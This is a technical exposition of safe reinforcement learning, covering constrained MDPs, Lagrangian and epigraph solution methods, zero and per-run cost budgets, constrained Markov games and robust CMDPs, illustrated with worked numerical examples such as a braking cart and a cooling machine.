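Most safe reinforcement learning limits how much harm a controller may do on average, rather than working out which states it can keep safe. Li and colleagues call this approach trajectory safety, and they use stepwise safety for a limit that must hold at every step. The standard model for trajectory safety is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

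A CMDP adds a cost $c(x,u)$ to the ordinary decision process. The cost might be 1 whenever the machine breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, or it might measure the energy used in a step. Each policy then has a reward return and a cost return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the budget. The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and any randomness in the machine. The standard model has no adversary, although later versions add one.

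Suppose a controller makes a single decision with an expected cost budget of 0.1. A risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, and a safe action has reward 5 and cost 0. If the controller takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected reward is $5 + 5p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best choice within the budget is $p = 0.1$, which gives an expected reward of 5.5. About 100 of every 1,000 runs then exceed the limit, but the controller still satisfies the constraint because the constraint applies only to the average. A limit that must hold in every state would rule out the risky action and reduce the reward to 5.

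The best policy in this example has to randomise, because a deterministic controller that stays within the budget must always act safely. A single constraint is enough to require this, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optimal policies with problems that have several constraints.

Discounting lets a controller violate the limit more often than the budget suggests. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 230 counts as only 0.099, so a controller that is certain to crash once, at step 230 or later, meets a budget of 0.1. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows at most 10 per cent of runs to violate the limit, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this fact in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

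### Turning the budget into a price

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to charge the controller for its costs. The price is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the cost limit, the inner minimization drives $\lambda$ towards infinity and the score towards minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and the score is $J(\pi)$. The max-min problem therefore has the same solution as the original one. It has the form of a zero-sum game, but the second player only chooses $\lambda$ and does not act in the environment.

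For a fixed $\lambda$, what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which any standard algorithm can work on. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then runs it to estimate $J_c$ and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

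In the one-decision example, the score is $5 + 0.1\lambda + (5-\lambda)p$, so the controller's best reply is always to take the risk when $\lambda < 5$ and never to take it when $\lambda > 5$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha = 1$, and the controller plays safe when the two actions tie, each risky round raises $\lambda$ by 0.9 and each safe round lowers it by 0.1. Six risky rounds bring $\lambda$ to 5.4, and the process then settles into a cycle of one risky round and nine safe ones. Over the cycle, the controller takes the risk 10 per cent of the time, which is the right answer, but in any single round its policy is either always risky or always safe.

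The main convergence results concern averages of this kind. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, replace the full best reply with a gradient step on the policy. For finite states and actions, they prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average cost above the limit both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, though the last policy may still exceed the limit.

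Alternating in this way amounts to minimising over $\lambda$ the best score that any policy can reach at that $\lambda$. In general, this reversed order gives only an upper bound on the true optimum. In the example, the best score is $10 - 0.9\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 5 and $5 + 0.1\lambda$ beyond that, so its minimum is 5.5 and the bound is exact. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bound is exact for every CMDP with bounded rewards that meets *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to stay strictly under the budget.

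Their proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Rewards and costs are linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by some policy. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and the optimal multiplier is the slope of that function. In the example, the best reward is $5 + 5d$ for budgets $d$ up to 1, so the slope is 5 and raising the budget by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.05. Linearity in the frequencies also lets a linear programme solve small CMDPs directly.

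Slater's condition also keeps the price finite. If a policy $\bar\pi$ leaves an amount $\xi$ of the budget unspent, Ding and colleagues show that

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The always-safe policy earns 5 and leaves 0.1 unspent, which gives $(5.5 - 5)/0.1 = 5$, exactly the optimal price.

### A budget of zero

A budget of 0.1 permits 100 violations in 1,000 runs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues for a budget of zero whenever a violation would be catastrophic. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. With a cost of 1 whenever the safety margin $h(x)$ is negative, a zero budget therefore excludes every violation that has any chance of happening, however small or late. In the one-decision example it forces $p = 0$, as the limit on every state does.

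However, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. This is not always a problem, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* approximates large CMDPs by finite ones without any Slater-type condition. In a finite CMDP that has a solution, the linear programme always provides a finite optimal multiplier. In the one-decision example with a zero budget, any multiplier of 5 or more is optimal.

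With continuous actions, a finite optimal Lagrange multiplier may not exist. Suppose a controller picks a speed $s$ between 0 and 1, crashes with probability $s$ at a cost of 1, and earns $5 + 5\sqrt{s}$. Near $s = 0$, a small increase in speed adds much more reward than expected cost. The optimal multiplier for a budget $d$ is $2.5/\sqrt{d}$, which is 25 for a budget of 0.01 and 250 for a budget of 0.0001. When the budget is zero, the best reply to a multiplier $\lambda$ above 2.5 is $s = (2.5/\lambda)^2$, which is never zero, so the multiplier grows without limit. With a step size of $\alpha = 1$, it reaches about 27 after 1,000 updates, and the controller still crashes in 0.9 per cent of runs. After a million updates, the multiplier is about 266 and the crash rate is 0.009 per cent.

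Wagner and colleagues point out that under a zero budget the multiplier can never decrease, since $J_c - 0$ is never negative. A poor policy early in training can therefore raise the multiplier, and later good behaviour cannot lower it. If the multiplier starts low, however, the controller may stay unsafe for a long time. A positive budget, unlike a zero one, can also be tightened slightly to leave a safety margin against estimation errors. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) does this, and shows that Slater's condition is necessary for any algorithm that learns from a fixed data set to achieve zero violation.

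Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for the zero-budget problem. Each update can change the policy only by a limited amount. It must achieve a fixed share (75 per cent in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction possible within that limit, and can use the rest of the change to increase reward. They compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier methods, all with budgets set to zero, on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. On a task where a robot must reach goals among hazards, the earlier methods completed between 15 and 88 per cent of runs without a violation, and the safest of them earned a negative reward. SB-TRPO completed 68 per cent without a violation and earned a positive reward. On an easier task, where a hopping robot must respect a speed limit, SB-TRPO and several earlier methods had essentially no violations, so setting the budget to zero gave near-zero violations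 only where the task was easy.

One unsafe starting state can also make the whole problem infeasible. Suppose that the braking cart starts at a random point of its constraint set. From a sixth of these points, every controller violates a limit, even without a disturbance. If each run that violates a limit costs 1, every policy has an expected cost of at least 0.167, so no policy meets a budget of zero, or even of 0.1. The multiplier then rises at every update, without bound. An exact solution with a huge multiplier would reasonably put cost first and use reward to break ties. In a neural network, however, the multiplier amplifies small errors in the estimated cost, which can then outweigh any difference in reward, even in states where the cart is safe. Removing the starting points that no controller can keep safe would solve the problem, but the designer would already have to know the safe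 region.

Finally, an expected cost of zero holds only for the dynamics and opponents included in the expectation. If a cart starts at $x = 1$ with $v = 1.2$ and nothing pushes it, full braking stops it before the wall. A controller that brakes this way therefore has zero cost in a simulator without disturbances, but the cart hits the wall under a steady push of 0.5.

Adding random pushes to the simulator helps little, because pushes drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step nearly cancel out. The cart can still crash, so in theory a zero budget rules this start out, but the probability is below one in $10^{40}$, too small for simulation to find a crash in practice. Even 1,000 runs without a violation show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent. An adversary that picks the worst push at every step finds the crash in one run.

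### One price or one for every state

A positive budget also leaves open who bears the risk. Suppose that the one-decision problem has two equally likely starting states, A and B. The safe action pays 5 in both. The risky action costs 1 in both, but pays 10 in A and only 7 in B. The best policy depends on how the limit treats the two starts:

| Limit | Risk taken in A | Risk taken in B | Average reward |
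|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost over both starts at most 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 5.50 |
| Expected cost from each start at most 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 5.35 |
| No violation from either start | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

Under the ordinary CMDP constraint in the first row, the controller uses the whole budget where risk increases reward the most, and anyone who starts in A faces twice the stated limit. Solving the problem again for A alone, with the same budget of 0.1, would give 10 per cent instead of 20, so the plan that is optimal from the outset is no longer optimal when it reaches A. This conflicts with Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal too. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes the conflict for constraints on the expected long-run frequencies of states and actions. Constraints on each individual run avoid this conflict.

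*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) imposes the limit in the second row, which requires an expected cost of at most $d$ from every feasible starting state. Each of these states therefore has its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. In the example, the multipliers are 5 in A and 2 in B, whereas the first row had a single multiplier of 5. A continuous machine has infinitely many states, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the state.

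The multiplier is then zero in states where the constraint does not bind and finite where it holds exactly. Where no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound during training, and the method aims for the safest policy available there. In practice, Ma and colleagues treat the multiplier as infinite above a chosen threshold. States where the limit cannot be met therefore no longer make the whole problem infeasible, as they do with a single budget. But the limit still applies to cost averaged over random outcomes from each starting state, so a 10 per cent chance of a crash from every start satisfies a limit of 0.1.

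Ma and colleagues prove that when all starts are feasible, every policy that meets the limit from each start also meets it on average. The best reward under the stricter limit therefore cannot be higher than the best reward under the average limit. Another of their theorems, which assumes some convexity, states that it is at least as high. When all starts are feasible, both results can hold only if the two optima are equal, but in the table they differ. Their experiments found higher rewards than earlier methods, but this reflects how well the methods train.

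Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier penalises costs equally everywhere, which tends to make a policy too timid in safe regions and still unsafe near hazards. They also explain why a multiplier network is hard to train. Its standard update changes the network's weights $w$ by

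$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(J_c(\pi,x) - d)\,\nabla_w \lambda_w(x)\big],$$

where $J_c(\pi,x)$ is the expected cost from state $x$. Raising the price at a dangerous state also raises it at similar states that may be safe. When the policy changes and visits other states, the network may forget the prices it had learned for hazards that are still there. Both effects add to the swings that a single multiplier already shows.

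Their remedy has two parts. The first adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the objective. In the one-decision example, every $p$ gives the same score when the Lagrange multiplier is 5, which is why the policy jumped between extremes. A penalty of $5\,(p - 0.1)^2$ breaks this tie. When the multiplier is zero, the penalty applies only above the limit of 0.1, and the best reply is $p = 0.6$. The matching update raises the multiplier by 10 times the excess of 0.5, to 5. The penalty then applies below the limit too, so $p = 0.1$ is the only best reply, and the policy settles after one update instead of cycling endlessly. The second part computes the desired new multiplier at each sampled state and trains the network to reproduce it by ordinary regression. This follows the intended update more closely than a gradient step on the weights does.

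Even with a separate multiplier for each state, the multipliers can never decrease if the constraint requires an expected cost of zero, because the violation is again never negative. The safety value that Li and colleagues use avoids this because it can be positive or negative. A state with a safety value of 0.3 is strictly inside the limit, so an update based on that value can lower the state's multiplier.

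Li and colleagues impose the constraint in the third row of the table and add the adversary. The safety margin must be non-negative at every step of every trajectory, whatever the starting state, random outcomes or adversary's actions. This constraint applies only in the safe region, where some policy can satisfy it. Elsewhere, the controller ignores reward and tries to keep the violation small.

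### Budgets within a single run

An expected budget is the right model when costs add up across runs and only the total matters. Wagner and colleagues give resource consumption and wear as examples. A warehouse that runs thousands of trips a day pays for the average wear on its robots' tyres, so limiting the wear on every trip would reduce reward without any benefit. An expected budget also suits a tolerable rate of errors, provided that each error is cheap to correct.

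An energy limit can apply to the average over many runs or to each run. An electricity bill averages over many trips, but each vehicle has to finish its trip on what is in its tank. McMahan and Zhu (2023) point out in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a car can run out of fuel even when its expected consumption is within the limit. Several recent models therefore apply the budget within each run.

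*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires the total damage in a run to stay within a budget with probability one. In its example, a controller repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the run. With a budget of 2, a policy that ignores the past and goes left with probability 2/3 meets the budget on average, but exceeds it in 8/27, or about 30 per cent, of runs. A policy that counts the damage can go left exactly twice and then right, so it never exceeds the budget, and it earns the same average reward if every move left earns the same amount.

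The controller therefore needs to remember how much of its budget is left. Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest budget $k^*(x,u)$ with which it can safely take action $u$ in state $x$:

$$k^*(x,u) = \max_{x'}\Big[\,\text{damage}(x,u,x') + \min_{u'} k^*(x',u')\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over every next state that has positive probability, and the damage counts as 1 if it can occur at all. As in the recursion for the safety value, the worst next state decides, however unlikely it is. This recursion also has many solutions, because adding 1 to every entry gives another, but starting from zero and applying it repeatedly leads to the right one. The states that offer an action with $k^* = 0$ are those from which the controller can avoid damage altogether. They form a safe region against chance, without an adversary.

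The anytime constraint of McMahan and Zhu is stricter when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. The running total must stay within the budget at every moment, so refuelling later cannot make up for running out of fuel on the way. There is an optimal policy that never randomises, which a CMDP does not guarantee, but finding it is harder. Even with one state and two actions, the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. It is therefore NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms for costs that need few digits of precision, and for policies that may exceed the budget slightly.

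*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay below a threshold set for the current state, after every history that the policy can produce. One application is an online service with an error budget, which should not enter a congested state that makes many failures likely, even if its average failure rate since launch is low. In the table's example, this rule gives the second row because each start counts as a separate history.

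The controller needs memory here too. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, two starting states, with cost thresholds of 0 and 1, lead to the same later state, where an action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, but one that also depends on the starting state can take it after the second start, which is half of the runs. Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time. That policy may exceed each threshold by a small chosen amount, which would matter little for service errors but would be unacceptable for a limit that the machine must never cross.

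## Expected-cost limits with an adversary added

An expected-cost budget limits the average cost over random outcomes, but an adversary chooses its moves. Researchers have added an adversary to the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in two ways. In a constrained Markov game, a second player chooses actions, and the limits still apply to expected cost. In a robust constrained MDP, "nature" picks the machine's transition probabilities from a fixed set, and the policy must stay within budget whatever nature picks. The two models can give a machine very different degrees of protection.

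### Whose budget it is

Suppose the protagonist makes a single decision, to drive a cart fast or slow, while the adversary either drags on the cart or shoves it. The table gives the protagonist's reward. A crash has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1.

| | Drag | Shove |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 8 | 6, and the cart crashes |
| **Slow** | 3 | 5 |

If the protagonist goes fast with probability $p$ and the adversary shoves with probability $q$, the expected cost is $pq$.

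The usual solution concept is the *constrained Nash equilibrium*. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) defines it for players who each have their own reward and constraint. In equilibrium, every player's constraint holds, and no player can gain by switching to another policy that still meets its own constraint.

If only the protagonist has a budget, the only equilibrium is $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$. The protagonist would gain by going fast more often, but the crash probability of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ already uses up the budget. The adversary gets 5.5 whether it drags or shoves, so it has no reason to change its policy. But it could also shove every time at no loss, and the cart would then crash in half of all runs. The definition allows this because it checks the protagonist's constraint only against the adversary's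 equilibrium policy.

A robust constraint requires $pq \le 0.1$ for every $q$, so the protagonist can go fast at most 10 per cent of the time. A third possibility is that both players must respect the same budget.

| Who must keep expected crashes to 0.1 | Chance of going fast | Reward | Crash rate if the adversary always shoves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protagonist, at equilibrium | 50% | 5.5 | 50% |
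| Both players, at equilibrium | 50% to 100% | 5.5 to 7.8 | 50% to 100% |
| The protagonist, against every adversary | 10% | at least 3.5 | 10% |

The game with a shared budget has many equilibria, because the more often one player takes its risky action, the less often the other may do so. At one extreme, the cart always goes fast and the adversary shoves only 10 per cent of the time, because shoving more often would break the shared limit, which a real attacker would have no reason to obey. Only the robust constraint in the last row is useful for a safety attack.

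### Learning a constrained game by playing it

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies two players with opposed rewards who share a cost budget. They play $T$ episodes of $L$ steps each and do not know the transition probabilities in advance. The reward function may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the costs are random.

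Each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect. The protagonist's *occupancy measure* $q(x,u)$ is the probability that, at a given step, it is in state $x$ and takes action $u$. If $w(y,a)$ is the same quantity for the adversary, in its own state $y$, the expected reward of the step is

$$\sum_{x,u,y,a} q(x,u)\,w(y,a)\,r(x,u,y,a).$$

This is linear in each of $q$ and $w$ when the other is fixed. Each player's achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, so the game becomes a constrained saddle-point problem.

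An ordinary Lagrangian does not suit a shared budget. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward penalises the protagonist for crashes, but it also gives the adversary, which tries to minimise the total, an incentive to cause them. The 2023 algorithm therefore uses a generalised Lagrangian with two policies and a dual variable that serves as the multiplier. It updates both policies by online mirror descent, which moves each one towards a better score while penalising large changes, and updates the dual variable by a gradient step. Optimistic estimates of the unknown transitions make the players explore.

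The guarantee covers two totals. Regret adds up how far play falls short of a constrained equilibrium chosen with hindsight, and the violation adds up the cost above the budget. Both grow no faster than

$$(|\mathcal X| + |\mathcal Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T\,(|\mathcal U| + |\mathcal A|)},$$

apart from constants and logarithms, where the bars count each player's states and actions. With ten states and two actions per player and ten steps per episode, this comes to $400\sqrt{T}$. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound guarantees an average excess of at most 0.1 only after 16 million episodes.

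The separate states are a bigger obstacle to using this result against disturbances, because the opponent can affect the protagonist's reward and the shared budget but cannot push the protagonist's cart.

### Why each player needs room to spare

The standard proof that an equilibrium exists in a finite game uses a linear programme over occupancy measures to find each player's best constrained reply to the other players' fixed policies. A fixed-point theorem then shows that there is a set of policies that are all best replies to one another, which is an equilibrium.

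The theorem fails if a player's options can change abruptly. Suppose the cart's budget is zero instead of 0.1. If the adversary shoves with any positive probability, the protagonist must always go slow. If it never shoves, the protagonist may always go fast, and does. But the adversary's best reply is to shove a fast cart and drag a slow one, so no equilibrium exists, even with randomised policies.

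Existence proofs exclude this case by assuming a version of Slater's condition, which requires each player to have a policy that strictly satisfies its own constraint, whatever the other players do. A budget of 0.1 meets this condition for the protagonist because going slow uses none of the budget against any adversary. The set of policies the protagonist is allowed to use then shrinks gradually as $q$ rises, and the equilibrium at $p = 0.5$ exists. For the shared-budget game, the condition requires only a pair of policies that together stay strictly under the limit.

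Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's 2021 proof covers very general state spaces, but only for games in which rewards and transition probabilities are sums of one term per player. Two forces that add up on one cart do not meet this requirement, because the next-state probabilities themselves must add up. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, drop the requirement and also cover undiscounted rewards, provided that play ends within a bounded expected time. Both proofs still assume that the next state has a probability density, which a noise-free system with continuous states, such as the simulated CartPole, does not have.

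Finding an equilibrium is also a problem because dynamic programming does not generally solve constrained games. In *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games*, the players solve the game at the current multiplier, simulate the resulting costs for a fixed time, update the multiplier and repeat. The sequence of solutions forms a nonstationary Nash solution, meaning its policies change over time. This resembles the CMDP method that cycled between always risky and always safe policies, where only the average was right.

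### When reward and cost have different worst cases

Robust constrained MDPs replace the second player with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models. The problem is to maximise the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case cost within the budget:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal P} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal P} J_{c,P}(\pi) \le d.$$

Most methods assume that the set is *rectangular*, meaning nature can choose separately for each state and action. A bounded disturbance that reacts to the control action fits this assumption. Grand-Clément links such sets to perfect-information games, and links sets where nature chooses separately for each state but not for each action to simultaneous-move games.

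The formula has two separate choices of $P$. The minimum is a performance attack and the maximum is a safety attack, and the two attacks may need different models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state example to show how this affects the Lagrangian method.

The first state can represent a machine working and the second the machine cooling down. Each step of work earns a reward of 1, and the constraint sets a minimum for the discounted time spent cooling. When the controller requests cooling, nature picks the probability that the request fails, between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of cooling, the machine returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, so the total discounted time is 2.

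Nature lowers the reward most by choosing 0.25, which makes the machine cool as often as possible, and reduces cooling most by choosing 0.75. If discounted cooling time must be at least 0.1, the controller has to request cooling 42 per cent of the time, and its guaranteed reward is 1.727. On any single machine, discounted working and cooling time add up to 2, but the two guarantees add up to only 1.827 because their worst cases occur on different machines.

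Reversing the order, so that the Lagrange multiplier is chosen last, gives 1.755. At the critical multiplier of 2.45 per unit of cooling, never requesting cooling and always requesting it both score 2, while the correct policy, which requests cooling 42 per cent of the time, scores 1.973. In an ordinary CMDP, every mixture would tie at the critical multiplier. Here, the Lagrangian method does not select the correct policy at any multiplier.

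The gap in this example is under 2 per cent of the reward. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, for a cooling requirement of 1, but that version of the problem has no solution because no policy can guarantee cooling above 0.222. For a requirement of 0.1, their formulas give values of 1.727 and 1.755, which are enough to show that a gap exists.

The proof that CMDPs have zero duality gap relies on reward and cost being linear in the same table of visit frequencies. When reward and cost have different worst-case models, each has its own table, so the proof no longer applies. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) similarly observes that, for long-run average costs, the visit frequencies that policies produce under their worst-case models need not form a convex set.

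### Why greedy and gradient methods get stuck

Even with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the best policy is hard to find. Greedy algorithms, which choose the best action in each state, rely on Bellman's principle, which can fail when reward and cost have separate worst cases. Suppose the multiplier is 1 and an agent in state A can follow either a bold plan with reward 4 and cost 2 or a cautious plan with reward 1 and cost 0. A greedy algorithm picks the bold plan because its score, reward minus cost, is 2, while the cautious plan's score is 1.

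One step earlier, nature decides whether the machine enters A or another state, B, which has reward 1 and cost 0. The bold plan's worst reward is 1, in B, and its worst cost is 2, in A, so it scores −1. The cautious plan's worst reward is 1 and its worst cost is 0, so it scores 1. The best plan for A therefore depends on where the machine started. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that greedy iteration, which works for robust problems and constrained problems separately, cannot in general solve problems that are both.

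Adjusting the whole policy by gradient steps can leave training stuck at a poor policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two transition models, in which the reward and constraint gradients cancel at such a policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, the policy's penalised score is at least 1.69 worse than the best possible score, on a scale where the total discounted cost can reach 10.

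### Searching for the highest reachable reward

Kitamura and colleagues' remedy was to avoid adding the two objectives together. The *epigraph form* turns the reward into another constraint, with a target $b$, and looks for the highest target that some policy can reach:

$$\max\; b \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_\pi \max\big\{\, b - J_{\text{worst}}(\pi),\;\; J_{c,\text{worst}}(\pi) - d \,\big\} \le 0.$$

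The first entry in the braces is the shortfall in reward and the second is the excess cost. An inner loop reduces whichever is larger, using only its gradient. An outer loop raises the target if the inner loop succeeds and lowers it otherwise, halving the range of possible answers each time.

For the cooling machine, the reward lies between 0 and 2. The search accepts the targets 1 and 1.5, rejects 1.75, and then accepts 1.625, 1.688 and 1.719. It is converging to 1.727. Rejecting 1.75 also ruled out 1.755, the value given by the Lagrangian method.

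The 2024 paper claimed that the search finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ evaluations, which would have made the search the first method with such a guarantee. The claim depended on a theorem that the inner loop cannot get stuck, and that theorem is false. An erratum withdraws both results.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample with three states and two transition models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another achieves 0.1. Every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent that starts there with small steps stays close to it. Both models are worst cases for this policy, and any small change that lowers the cost under one raises it under the other.

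They also prove that, with rectangular uncertainty, finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy meets the constraints. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore provide the general guarantee unless P = NP. For a discount factor of 0.9, the hardness result covers any error below 0.37. But it allows any finite number of constraints, so it does not show that a problem with a single safety limit is hard.

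The epigraph form is still correct, because the outer search finds the right target if a method other than gradient descent solves the inner problem. Gradient descent solves the inner problem when each policy has a single worst-case transition model, or when the same actions are improvements under all of its worst-case models. The cooling machine fails the first condition at the policy the search is meant to find, where the reward shortfall and the constraint shortfall are both zero but come from different models. Descent still succeeds in that example because there is only one number to adjust.

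In the 2024 experiments, the epigraph method quickly found policies that met all five constraints and had low cost, while the Lagrangian methods failed to do so in some settings. The test problems were random and had five to seven states. The results suggest that the traps may be uncommon in small random problems, but they are little evidence about large problems or problems that an adversary designs.

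### Getting duality back

Zhang and colleagues close the duality gap by also allowing mixtures of deterministic policies. The controller draws one policy from a list at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. They define a mixture's worst-case reward as the average of its policies' worst-case rewards, weighted by the probability of drawing each, and treat the constraints the same way. Both are then linear in these probabilities, so strong duality holds under Slater's condition.

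On the cooling machine, the controller would draw "always request cooling" for 45 per cent of episodes and "never request cooling" for the rest. The average guarantee for cooling is then 0.1 and the average reward is 1.755, the figure that no single policy could reach. But in 55 per cent of episodes the machine does not cool at all. If cooling is needed to prevent a breakdown in each episode, the mixture meets the constraint on average but leaves the machine unprotected in those episodes.

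The controller must also draw one policy at random and keep following it, rather than average the policies' action probabilities at each step. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues objected that proofs for such mixtures had treated the two as equivalent. Here, the averaged policy requests cooling with probability 0.45 at every step and guarantees a reward of only 1.711.

Even with duality, the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier can be hard to compute. Zhang and colleagues give an efficient method for *R-contamination* sets, in which nature can replace the normal next state with any other state with a fixed probability $R$. Their method plans over a shortened horizon, and they tested it on a car-racing task. For other uncertainty sets, the method relies on a subroutine that nobody has shown how to run efficiently.

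Ma and colleagues use no multipliers. Their algorithm, RRPO, checks the current policy's worst-case values in each round. If the policy violates a constraint, the next update improves that constraint's value. If the policy is feasible but has a lower reward than the best feasible policy so far, the update improves the reward. Otherwise, RRPO records the policy and raises the reward target.

After $T$ rounds, the shortfall in reward and the allowed violation are both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest difference between transition models in the uncertainty set. Longer training cannot remove the second term, so the guarantee is strongest when there is almost no uncertainty. The original version of the paper left this term out, and a reader pointed out the mistake during public review. In a test on a four-by-six grid, RRPO learned a long route that stayed safe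 when the floor was slippery, while its non-robust predecessor took the short, risky one.

### What the guarantees mean for a single run

If a policy meets a robust budget of 0.1, with a cost of 1 per violation and no discounting, then at most 10 per cent of runs contain a violation, whichever model nature picks. This guarantee still applies across runs rather than to each one. In the fast-or-slow game, a protagonist that goes fast 10 per cent of the time meets the budget against every adversary, but a shove is certain to crash it whenever it goes fast.

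If the starting state is fixed and both the controller and the dynamics are deterministic, each choice of disturbances produces exactly one run, whose cost is a whole number. A worst-case cost limit of 0.1 then rules out every violation from that start. Random starts, randomised policies, noisy dynamics and discounting all weaken this guarantee.

The game-theoretic guarantees are weaker for a single run. A constrained Nash equilibrium limits expected cost only while the opponent keeps to its equilibrium policy. A regret bound covers the whole training period and does not restrict when crashes happen. In the example with 16 million episodes, a budget of 0.1 and an average excess of 0.1 would allow 3.2 million crashes. Li and colleagues use a stepwise limit, which does not rely on averages.

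## Dual policy iteration: maximising reward only where safety can be guaranteed

Li and colleagues turn a constraint on every future step into a set of permitted actions for each state. Inside the safe region, the protagonist pursues reward using only those actions. Outside it, where the worst-case adversary can force a violation, the protagonist ignores reward and keeps its safety margin as high as it can.

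### From a safety limit to permitted actions

In the constrained game $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{A}, f, r, h, \gamma)$, write $\mathcal{R}$ for the safe region and $V_h^*$ for the safety value. If the players start with the moves $u$ and $a$ and play their best afterwards, the lowest margin is

$$Q_h^*(x,u,a) = \min\{h(x),\; V_h^*(x')\}, \qquad x' = f(x,u,a).$$

An action is *admissible* if this number is non-negative for every disturbance:

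$$\mathcal{U}^*(x) = \big\{u : \min_a Q_h^*(x,u,a) \ge 0\big\}.$$

The safe region consists of the states where the best action's worst case is non-negative, so every state in it has at least one admissible action. An admissible action always leads to another state with a non-negative safety value, so a protagonist that uses only admissible actions never leaves the region.

On the braking cart, this restricts the protagonist only in a thin layer along the edge of the region. When the cart moves at speed 1 and is exactly 1 away from the wall, full braking is the only admissible action. With about 0.02 more track, every action is admissible for the next step, even full acceleration combined with a full push.

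A protagonist that never leaves the region meets the limit automatically, so the game no longer needs a constraint. This leaves the *induced game* $(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U}^*(x), \mathcal{A}, f, r, \gamma)$, an ordinary zero-sum Markov game in which the available actions depend on the state. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) recalls the classical results that discounted games with finitely many states and actions have an equilibrium and that neither player in them gains by remembering the past.

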